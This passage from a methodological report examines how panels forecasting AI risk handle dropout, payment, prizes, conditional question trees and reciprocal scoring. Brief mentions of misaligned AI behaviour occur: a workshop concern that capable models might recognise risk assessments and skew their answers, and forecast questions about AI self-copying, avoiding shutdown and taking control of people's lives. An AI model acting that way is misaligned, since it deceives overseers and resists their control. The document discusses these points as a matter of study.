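- **When someone is absent,** the model infers their likely forecast from the people who did answer. If the absent person usually agreed with a particular colleague, most of their influence passes to that colleague. If they were hard to predict from anyone else, their influence goes into a constant term. The combined forecast also becomes more uncertain, since there is less information behind it.
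- **When someone joins,** the model adjusts the other weights so that adding the newcomer does not by itself move the combined forecast. It moves only once the newcomer's actual forecast comes in.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. More than 130 people have taken part in the survey, and the researchers used the 16 with the most forecasts. They set up the model on 42 quarters of data and evaluated it on the next 57. For each method, the table gives the error of the central forecast relative to a plain average, and a score for the whole range of outcomes the method predicted.

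| Method | Error of the central forecast (lower is better) | Score for the predicted range (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of whoever answered | 1.00 | 0 |
| Last answer carried forward | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Gaps filled with the person's own average | 1.05 | +2.2 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 1.13 | −0.9 |
| Model that infers absent forecasts | 0.92 to 0.93 | +32 to +33 |

For each of the 57 quarters, the score takes the ratio of the probability density a method gave the actual outcome to the density the plain average gave it, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A total of 33 means the method gave the outcome about 1.8 times as much density as the plain average did in a typical quarter. But the gains came mostly from the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the method sometimes did worse than the plain average during the middle of the period.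 Both simple ways of filling gaps produced worse central forecasts than ignoring the missing people.

Johnson and colleagues also found that forecasters who took part more often made smaller errors, and concluded that participation is probably not random. Capistrán and Timmermann had tested whether inaccurate forecasters in the US survey were more likely to quit. They found very weak evidence of this, and for several variables the relationship was reversed. The findings are compatible because Capistrán and Timmermann tried to predict who would leave among people with at least ten forecasts, while Johnson and colleagues compared people's overall participation with their overall error. Regular participants might be better forecasters, or occasional ones might have happened to answer in harder quarters. If AI experts who take part more often also make smaller errors, a panel's short-range accuracy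 could improve over time simply because its less accurate members answer less often.

The method would be hard to use for AI risk. It uses actual inflation figures, which arrive every quarter, to estimate how reliable each forecaster is, and nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes. It also needs a long series of answers to the same question, and LEAP did not repeat any question until its eighth wave. Finally, the method is designed to forecast inflation well, which it can do without getting any individual's opinion right, but a panel of AI experts also exists to record what those experts think.

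Organisers can still apply the principle that the published uncertainty should increase when a respondent drops out. A median from 200 experts looks as precise as one from 339 unless someone reports the difference.

### Reporting bounds

Organisers can also report how far the missing answers could move the result. For a median, they need to know only what share of the panel is missing. They calculate the median once with all the missing answers ranked below those received, and again with them all ranked above. If a quarter of the panel is missing, the full panel's median must lie between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the answers received. If half is missing, the answers received put no limit on the full panel's median.

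About a third of LEAP's experts and superforecasters were missing from the comparison of Wave 1 with Wave 8. The bounds on the full panel's median therefore run from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of the answers received. On a question that divides experts as much as the one about AI-discovered drugs, the bounds are about 10% and 50%, around a published median of 25%.

Bounds that wide are of little use for tracking a trend, so Engelberg and colleagues assume that nobody who missed a survey changed their forecast by more than the largest rise or fall among the people who answered both. Suppose that in the example the 75 remaining experts' changes ranged from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 3 points and averaged zero. The 25 who left had averaged 8.2%, so they would now average between 7.2% and 11.2%. The mean for all 100 would be between about 5.3% and 6.3%, compared with 5.5% in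 the first wave. Organisers could then rule out a large fall in concern, but not a small rise.

The assumption can fail if the people who left are those whose views changed most. The bounds also depend on the two most extreme changes in the panel, so one mistyped number can make them much wider. Engelberg and colleagues found that their bounds for the US survey were quite wide, even though forecasters mostly agree on inflation, the quantity they studied. Still, bounds let readers see how much of a published trend rests on assumptions about people who did not answer.

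### When repeated questions change the answers

Even if nobody left the panel, the trend could mislead, because answering a survey can change what people think or how they respond the next time. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. Matched panels don't correct for it, because everyone in them has answered before.

Some of the change comes from learning, such as from the background data and the digests of arguments that LEAP gives its panelists. For a question about how many US work hours involve generative AI, the Institute gave panelists a starting figure of 2%. In a later version of the same source, the range was 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who remembers the first figure may answer differently from one who sees only the revised one. Practice may also make experts better at handling probabilities, which would improve their forecasts but make them less typical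 of a field in which most people never estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Repetition can also make people stick to earlier answers. Engelberg and colleagues print the forecasts of two members of the US survey. In the first quarter of 2006, one of them spread probability over nine ranges for that year's inflation, and in the fourth quarter, with the year nearly over, entered the same nine percentages. The other put 95% on inflation of 2% to 3% in the first quarter, moved that 95% to the range above in the second, and by the fourth had put 70% back on 2% to 3%. We can't tell from the numbers whether the first forecaster copied the old answer or had learned nothing from three quarters of data, and in a matched panel either would look like a stable opinion.

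To measure conditioning, organisers can put the same question to long-standing members and to newcomers recruited by the same rules. The difference between the groups will also include the effect of attrition, since the long-standing members are the ones who chose to stay, but organisers can estimate that effect from Wave 1. In the example, the experts who stayed averaged 4.6% in Wave 1, 0.9 points below the original panel. Suppose that at a later wave they average 5.4% and newcomers average 6%. Attrition alone would produce a gap of 0.9 points, but the gap is 0.6, so conditioning has raised the long-standing members' answers by about 0.3 points. This assumes that the newcomers are like the original members when they joined, and that the stayers still tend to give lower answers by the same amount. In a panel of a few hundred people, random variation could easily hide an effect this small,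 so organisers would need to pool several questions.

### Language models in place of absent experts

Organisers might also ask a language model to answer for each missing expert. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether panels of models can reproduce expert estimates. Each panel had five copies of a model, and each copy had a persona, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. In the full procedure, the copies answer in rounds, as human experts do in a Delphi study.

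The researchers began with quantities they could check, the published success rates of AI agents on several cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' mean success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the models' skill disappeared, which suggests that their estimates relied on prior information about the agents.

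Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels. In one earlier study, two panels of security experts had estimated how likely attackers were to build working malware with an AI model's help, and the panels' averages differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Panel A, closer than the panels were to each other, which is encouraging for overall accuracy. But it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B, which is a problem for anyone using the model to fill gaps. If Panel B's members had dropped out of a larger survey, using the model's estimates in their place would have replaced their views with something close to Panel A's.

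The models' forecasts differed most from the experts' on questions like those that AI risk panels ask. They were close to the human medians on questions near known figures, but diverged on distant dates and open-ended counts. Both models forecast that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts forecast 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

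The model panels also disagreed much too little. On the measure Lorenz and Fritz use for a ransomware study, the spread among human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 after they saw each other's estimates, while the spread for GPT-5.1 fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Changing the persona moved a first estimate by 2.4 points on average, and changing the underlying model moved it by 4.8. After feedback between rounds, personas differed by only 0.5 points. Five personas on one model are therefore close to a single respondent answering five times. If organisers filled a third of a panel's seats with them, the experts would look far more united than they are.

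Filling in for missing experts with AI models could also create a new composition effect. The models on the Institute's risk dashboard gave a median of 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure on a similar question. Suppose a third of the experts stop answering and organisers replace each missing answer with 6%. If more than about three-quarters of the remaining experts are below 6%, the published median rises to roughly the 75th percentile of their answers. Otherwise it rises to 6%. Either way, it goes up although no expert has changed their mind. The series could jump again whenever organisers switch to a newer model, but if they kept the old one, its knowledge would become increasingly out of date.

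Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report other reservations about using AI models to estimate AI risk, raised at a workshop of 22 specialists. Models' estimates reflect their training data and tend to favour well-documented subjects. Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is also circular, and this could get worse if more capable models recognise when people are using them for risk assessment and skew their answers. Policymakers may trust the results less, even where the models forecast as well as people do. Participants still wanted researchers to test the approach, because experts who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues favour combining models with human oversight and note that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI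 risk.

Models may become better than experts at estimating these risks. Organisers who want the most accurate probability could then reasonably rely on them, and Lorenz and Fritz show that researchers can rerun a model panel whenever new evidence appears. But governments and researchers also use expert panels to find out whether people in the field are becoming more worried, whether economists disagree with lab staff, and which arguments have changed minds. A model's estimate isn't a record of what experts believe, and if an expert has stopped answering, a model can at best predict what that person would say.

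Organisers could test such predictions on experts who are still answering. They would give a model an expert's earlier forecasts and rationales, ask it to predict the expert's next answer, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as the expert's last answer plus the panel's average change. A model that did clearly better would be a reasonable tool for filling in missing answers. But the test would cover only experts who stayed, and those who left may be harder to predict. Organisers should therefore publish the predicted answers separately from the answers that experts gave.

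## Payment, survey length and frequency

The Forecasting Research Institute pays LEAP experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or $166.67 for each survey they complete. It pays superforecasters half as much, although they take twice as long to complete a survey. The hourly rates below are each payment divided by the median time that Murphy and colleagues recorded over the first three waves.

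| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page, so actual hourly pay was lower than pay calculated from the recorded time. An expert who spent another 22 minutes reading elsewhere earned about $152 an hour.

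A rate of $227 an hour equals a salary of about $455,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Most professors and think-tank staff earn less, while many senior researchers at leading AI labs earn more. This may be one reason only 3.5% of the industry staff the Institute invited took part, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Another may be that some lab staff need their employer's permission.

Superforecasters earned about a quarter as much per hour as experts, but 97% of them answered Wave 2, compared with 82% of experts. Pay may still matter, because superforecasters had already shown they would keep forecasting for little money. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, paid its volunteers a flat $150 to $250 a season for forecasting on a minimum number of questions, whatever their accuracy.

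The XPT's hourly rate is harder to estimate because part of the payment depended on performance. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single forecast. At that pace, 15 questions would take more than 22 hours, not counting discussion with teammates.

High pay does not guarantee participation when a survey is long. A survey on AI and the economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, offered experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) completed it. The survey offered superforecasters $60 an hour, and 38 of the 54 invited completed it.

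If everyone on the LEAP panel answered twelve surveys a year, payments would come to about $872,000 before prizes, with 78% going to experts. Actual payments are lower because people miss waves and because the Forecasting Research Institute completed only nine waves in about the first year. Open Philanthropy's grant averages $535,500 a year. Raising expert pay by half would add as much as $339,000 a year, so it matters whether higher pay keeps experts answering.

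### Evidence on pay, gaps and length

*Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* reports an experiment in which researchers asked 1,798 people on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to complete five sessions. The researchers paid participants £6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 an hour plus a bonus for completing the study. Independently of pay, they varied the gap between sessions, which was one, two or four weeks. Pay had no significant effect on how many people finished or how quickly they responded. The gap had a large effect, with 80% of people completing all five sessions when the gap was one week, compared with 50% when it was four weeks. Among personal characteristics, earlier experience on Prolific predicted retention best.

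These participants were online survey workers, not senior AI researchers. Their response to a raise from £6 to £9 an hour is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a raise from $227, and people who choose survey work have already accepted its usual pay.

The weekly group lost a smaller share of its members per session than the four-weekly group, but not per month. It lost 20% in the four weeks that five sessions took. The four-weekly group lost 50% over sixteen weeks, or about 16% every four weeks if the losses were even. Short gaps therefore suit researchers who want five answers from each person, but this result doesn't favour them for a panel meant to last three years, where losses per month matter more.

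Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025), in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, studied the same problem among 11,976 members of a UK panel recruited mainly by random sampling. All had completed at least one survey and been invited to another. Their model estimates the chance that someone who has answered every survey so far will miss the next one. Longer surveys, less enjoyable ones and longer gaps since the last invitation all raised that chance. Personality, which organisers can't change, also had a strong effect.

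The panel's organisers invited random subsets of members to most surveys, so members had very different histories, with gaps of 4 to 846 days between surveys. This makes the comparison more informative than if everyone had followed the same schedule. But the researchers did not assign survey length or enjoyment at random, and the panel represents the UK public, not AI researchers. Experts may tolerate long surveys on their own subject better than the public tolerates long surveys on many subjects, but they may also have much less free time.

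Earlier studies reviewed by Kostadintcheva and colleagues had mixed results on whether longer surveys reduce later participation. Members of one US panel were more likely to skip a survey after a longer questionnaire, but the number of surveys they had taken made no difference. In an experiment with face-to-face interviews, length had no effect on later participation, although the interviews were much further apart than surveys in an online panel. In a German panel, people who thought a survey was too long were less likely to answer the next one. Organisers could ask panelists how long a survey felt, as well as timing it.

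Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, list the frequency of waves, the burden on participants and a weak bond with the study among the features associated with dropout. Their review covers long-running studies of older people, in which illness and death are major causes of loss. Their advice that best applies to experts is to treat people differently according to their record, because past participation very strongly predicts future participation. An organiser with a limited budget could spend it on experts who have recently missed a wave instead of raising everyone's pay.

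### Flat fees and completion bonuses

A flat fee per survey rewards finishing quickly. LEAP pays $166.67 for any completed survey, so an expert who takes 20 minutes earns $500 an hour and one who takes two hours earns $83. The Institute relies on its screening rule, the prizes and panelists' own standards to discourage careless answers. Hourly pay doesn't reward speed, but it depends on people reporting their hours honestly, so organisers who use it usually set a maximum.

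Organisers pay a completion bonus only once a participant has done a set amount of the work. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a scheme like this for academics who forecast the results of social science studies. Panelists receive $200 for six months if they complete at least 80% of the surveys. If the platform posts 20 surveys, a panelist who completes the required 16 earns $12.50 for each. Those who also complete the next six months receive another $200, and the more accurate half of them get a $300 bonus.

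The reward for completing a survey depends on how close the panelist is to the threshold. Someone who has completed 15 surveys earns $200 for the sixteenth and nothing for any after that. Someone who has missed five of the 20 can no longer qualify and has no financial reason to answer the rest. The platform emails people who are about to fall short, which helps those who can still catch up. LEAP's fee has no threshold, so an expert who has missed four waves has as much financial reason to answer the fifth as anyone else.

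### Accuracy prizes

A flat fee pays the same for a careful forecast as for a guess. To reward accuracy, organisers can pay each person according to a proper scoring rule, for example $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question, so that people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Such payments are rare outside laboratories (Witkowski et al., 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Most organisers instead rank forecasters and give prizes only to those at the top.

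Paying forecasters by rank can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten panelists all believe that an event has a 20% chance, and $1,000 goes to whoever has the best score on that question, with ties splitting the money. If all ten report 20%, each expects $100. If one panelist reports 19% instead, they win alone if the event doesn't happen, and so expect $800. If they report 21%, they win alone if it happens, and so expect $200.

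The others have the same reason to change their forecasts. Once eight panelists say 0% and two say 100%, no one gains by switching. Each of the eight has an 80% chance of winning an eighth of the $1,000 prize, and each of the two has a 20% chance of winning half, so everyone expects $100. A panelist who switched from 0% to 100% would expect $67, one who switched from 100% to 0% would expect $89, and one who chose anything in between would never win. The mean forecast is still 20%, but the median is 0%, even though all ten panelists believe the probability is 20%. An organiser who published the median would report that experts consider the event impossible.

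Lichtendahl and Winkler proved in 2007 that competition distorts forecasts when there are two forecasters. Real tournaments have more questions and forecasters who disagree, which weakens this effect. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a larger contest with five questions and prizes for the top three places. They gave one forecaster perfect knowledge of the probabilities and 30 opponents of varying skill. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With roughly ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

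A LEAP wave has five or six questions, about as many as that simulated contest. Large prizes for the best forecasters in each wave would create much the same temptation, but ranking people over a year of questions would weaken it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. They plan to base prizes on proper scores, adjusted for each question's difficulty, but have not yet published the full method.

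Scoring by average accuracy can also cause people to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know the probability exactly, because their expected score on it is worse than 0.16. Scoring by total points relative to the other forecasters instead encourages people to answer questions they know nothing about, because they do better by copying the group's average, which adds no information, than by leaving the question blank.

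Prizes also need to be fair to people who join late. If the Institute ranked panelists by total points, someone who joined in Wave 6 could never catch up and would have little reason to try. Under LEAP's rules, a late joiner's exposure to prizes is proportional to the share of questions they answer, and answering a question never lowers anyone's chance of winning. A lottery could meet both conditions. Each answer would earn 100 × (1 − Brier score) tickets from a fixed supply, and if an unclaimed ticket were drawn, the prize would roll over. A panelist who answered half the questions would have about half the chance of winning of someone who answered them all, every extra answer would help, and honest forecasts would earn the most tickets on average.

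Accuracy payments give experts almost no incentive to be accurate on questions about catastrophes. An expert who believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.3% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.000049. If $100 depends on the score, they lose about half a cent in expectation, and only after the question resolves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to extreme risks. Most of the money in the XPT rewarded things other than accuracy, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes.

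### Prizes for written reasons

Organisers can judge a rationale straight away, even if the question won't resolve until 2100. In every LEAP wave, human judges and language models score the rationales, and the Institute gives prizes for the best. It keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't write to match them, but this also makes it hard for experts to improve, because they don't know what counts as a good rationale.

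These prizes also give forecasters a reason to explain good ideas, which competing on accuracy discourages because rivals can use them. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. The organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize eventually required each participant to post at least three comments. LEAP panelists have less reason to withhold their reasoning because they work alone and see a digest of the arguments only after the wave closes.

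Paying forecasters to share arguments does not guarantee that the arguments will change minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that XPT participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The payments may still have produced better records of why people disagreed.

### Does payment crowd out other motives?

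Some experts take part because they think forecasting is useful or because they promised to. Psychologists and economists have long debated whether paying people for something they would do anyway weakens these motives, an effect called crowding out.

A small payment can produce worse results than no payment. In the best-known experiment showing this, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), students in Israel took a 50-question IQ test. Those who received only a flat fee for coming answered about 28 questions correctly. Those who also received 0.1 shekels per correct answer got 23 right, while those offered 1 or 3 shekels got about 34. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that people who had received rewards for doing or finishing an interesting task were less likely to return to it in their free time, while people who had received praise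 were more likely to.

Rewards can, however, attract more people to give blood, long the standard example of a good deed that payment might spoil. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. They found that rewards brought in more donors and that more valuable rewards had a larger effect, although many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive.

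The evidence gives expert panels a reason to avoid token payments. An offer of $10 for 44 minutes might seem insulting to a professor who would have helped for nothing, but $167 is not a token payment. Paying well and then stopping is a greater risk. Deci and colleagues measured what people did after rewards ended, which is the situation a panel would face if its grant ran out. None of these experiments involved AI experts or lasted for years, so a panel would have to test the effect itself, for example by randomly assigning different fees to new members.

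Donating the fee to a charity of the expert's choice may avoid some of the problem. Mellström and Johannesson (2008) invited people in Sweden to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men's behaviour barely changed. A donation also suits experts whose visa or employer makes payment awkward. Like a flat fee, though, it rewards only completing the survey, and it appeals less to experts who want the money for themselves. Organisers could let each expert choose.

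### Reminders, shorter surveys and breaks

Reminders cost little to send, but their effect is hard to measure because organisers send them to people who ignored the first message. People who get reminders will therefore look less reliable than those who don't, even if the reminders work. One study that Kostadintcheva and colleagues reviewed found no link between reminders in one wave and later dropout, so it gives no sign that reminders drive people away.

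The UK panel's organisers also telephoned people who had not answered online. About 10% of all interviews took place by phone, and about 85% of those were with people who had ignored the online invitation. But people who had answered by phone were more likely to miss the next survey, so the organisers had to keep following up. For an expert panel, the equivalent would be a personal message from a researcher they know. Wagner and colleagues also recommend collecting several ways to reach each person. Industry experts should give an email address that will still work if they change jobs.

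If experts leave because the surveys are too long, organisers can give each person fewer questions. The median LEAP expert spends about eight minutes per question. If each expert answered two questions out of six, a survey would take about 16 minutes, close to the 10 to 15 minutes that the Pew Research Center aims for in its surveys of the US public. But with 300 experts, each question would get 100 answers instead of 300, so random error would be about 1.7 times as large. Organisers should assign the questions at random, so that experts can't choose only the ones they like, and give each person the same questions again a year later to compare the answers.

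Another way to cut the work by two-thirds is to divide the panel into three random groups and survey one group each month, so that each expert gets four surveys a year. If 94% of the panel stays from one monthly wave to the next, as in LEAP so far, 83% remain after three months. Rotation therefore keeps more people only if over 83% return after each three-month gap. Both the Prolific experiment and the UK study suggest that more people drop out when gaps are long, so shorter surveys every month look like the better choice. But with rotation, each expert answers a complete set of questions, so researchers can see, for example, whether those who expect fast economic growth also expect more catastrophes.

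Organisers can also let experts skip a wave without penalty. The Social Science Prediction Platform pays experts in full if they complete 80% of surveys, and LEAP deducts only the fee for the missed survey. If experts can click "skip this month" instead of just not responding, organisers know that they haven't left and can ask when to write again. But skipping may become a habit, or experts may skip the topics they find tiresome. Organisers could limit the second problem by asking experts to decide before they see the wave's topic.

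## Choosing questions that experts will keep answering

The questions that readers of AI risk forecasts care most about are the least rewarding to answer. Experts who forecast human extinction by 2100 will never get a score, because nobody will know in time who was right. Questions about next year resolve quickly, but they may have little to do with extinction, so a busy expert may not see the point of answering them. Karger and colleagues (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are scarce.

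The XPT's organisers found it hard to pick such proxies. They asked about early signs of danger, such as how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by 2024. According to Morris's 2023 account of the Forecasting Research Institute's lessons, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. If both groups make the same forecasts for 2030, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

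### Building a conditional tree

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find short-term questions that bear on the long run. A conditional tree is a diagram that links a distant outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Here the outcome was AI-caused extinction, which the researchers defined as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

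Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained the method in ten minutes or less and asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction. The interviewee then thought of events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly change that probability. An event had to be at least 10% likely to count. The interviewee picked one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. Under the same assumption, they looked for a second event by a later date, such as 2050, and then a third. Most trees therefore followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but they let interviewees choose their own dates because these were too late for people who expected fast AI progress.

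Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact resolution rules. One covers AI systems that take away people's control over their lives. It resolves as "yes" if AI systems in some country do any of several things by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings and some from their colleagues to choose 13 questions for a longer survey, in which participants spent about 20 minutes on each question. At that pace, a LEAP wave of six questions would take two hours.

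### Measuring how informative a question is

Take an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. The expert thinks that some encouraging event has a 25% chance of happening by 2030 if the world is going to avoid a catastrophe, but only a 5% chance if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the rest:

- **Chance that the event happens:** 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 20%
- **Chance of catastrophe if it happens:** (0.25 × 0.05) / 0.20 = 6.25%
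- **Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't:** (0.25 × 0.95) / 0.80 = 29.7%

The last two figures, weighted by how likely each is, average 25% again. Experts with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more or less worried on average, but they can expect to learn something, and to learn more when the two figures are far apart and each has a fair chance of applying.

McCaslin and colleagues measure this as the share of the expert's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. The expert's entropy starts at 0.81. It would fall to 0.34 if the event in the question happened and rise to 0.88 if it didn't, an average of 0.77 when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The question therefore removes about 5% of the uncertainty.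 Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses probabilities close to those in this example to illustrate a fairly good question. In its matching example for a sceptic, the probability starts at 1%, then rises to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. Learning the outcome removes about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty, although the probability moves by at most 2.4 percentage points.

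McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions settling by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. The best interview question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty by 2050, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. These averages come from eight people, so one person with a strong opinion could move them a lot. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether people do so until the questions settle.

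The answer to an informative question can still widen the gap between two groups. The question about AI taking control of people's lives ranked first among the 2030 questions for both superforecasters and experts. If the event happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise from 0.25% to over 3%, and the experts' from 17% to about 32%. The gap between them would grow from about 17 percentage points to nearly 29.

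### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It was looking for questions that would narrow the gap. The Institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

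Neither group changed its forecasts much. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

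One of the best short-term questions the Forecasting Research Institute found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, and a "no" would reassure the more concerned group. For a typical pair, one from each group, the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects, which are common in forecasting surveys, did worse.

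Much of the disagreement was about timing, and events before 2030 can do little to settle it. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies' agreement that even good short-term questions reveal only a little is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate. The forecasts date from 2022 and 2023 and may not reflect what these people believe now.

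The Forecasting Research Institute has since used conditional forecasts in LEAP. In Wave 9, it asked experts for both near-term figures and catastrophe forecasts under scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress. The Institute reports that the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

Panelists can use such answers to connect their forecasts for next year to their forecasts for 2100. For example, an expert might think slow and rapid progress equally likely and accept the experts' median chances of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid. Together these give a 6% chance. If the expert then judges the FBI's cybercrime figure for 2026 to be twice as likely under rapid progress as under slow, the chance of rapid progress rises from 50% to 67% and the chance of catastrophe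 from 6% to 7.3%. This assumes that cybercrime is related to catastrophe only through the pace of AI progress. The change is small, but it comes from a question that is resolved within about a year.

A repeated panel can also show whether experts change their minds about AI risk, which a single survey can't. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration found the question of whether their peers would do so highly informative. If the Institute repeats its Wave 9 catastrophe questions with the same people, each panelist will learn whether their peers' views have changed.

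### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

When a question won't resolve in time, organisers can score forecasts against other forecasters' answers, a method called intersubjective resolution. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth does best by working hard too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

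The researchers tested the method on questions whose outcomes became known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people on Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes, with forecasts scored against the real outcomes. The second competed for the same prizes, with forecasts scored by how close they were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided who got the prizes.

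| How participants could win | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |

The errors are on a standardised scale, where lower is better. People scored against superforecasters did as well as those scored against reality on the central forecast, and slightly worse across all five percentiles that each person gave. They did better than the lottery group on both measures. The method therefore got people to make a real effort when they expected no score from actual events. This is only indirect evidence about catastrophe forecasts, because the questions settled within four weeks and superforecasters could answer them well.

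The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing the consensus. A panelist who believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 2%, gets the best score by reporting 2%. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who wants both to be right and to match the others, and so reports a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, this panelist would report 6%. In their model, both goals lead to the same report because each forecaster's own evidence is also the best guide to what the others will say. The goals lead to different reports when a panelist knows that others disagree.

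Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias in their peers, and that large teams make private information less of a problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact has little reason to ignore it. To discourage laziness and cheating, they suggest judging people's written reasons, hiding who is on which team and using more than two teams.

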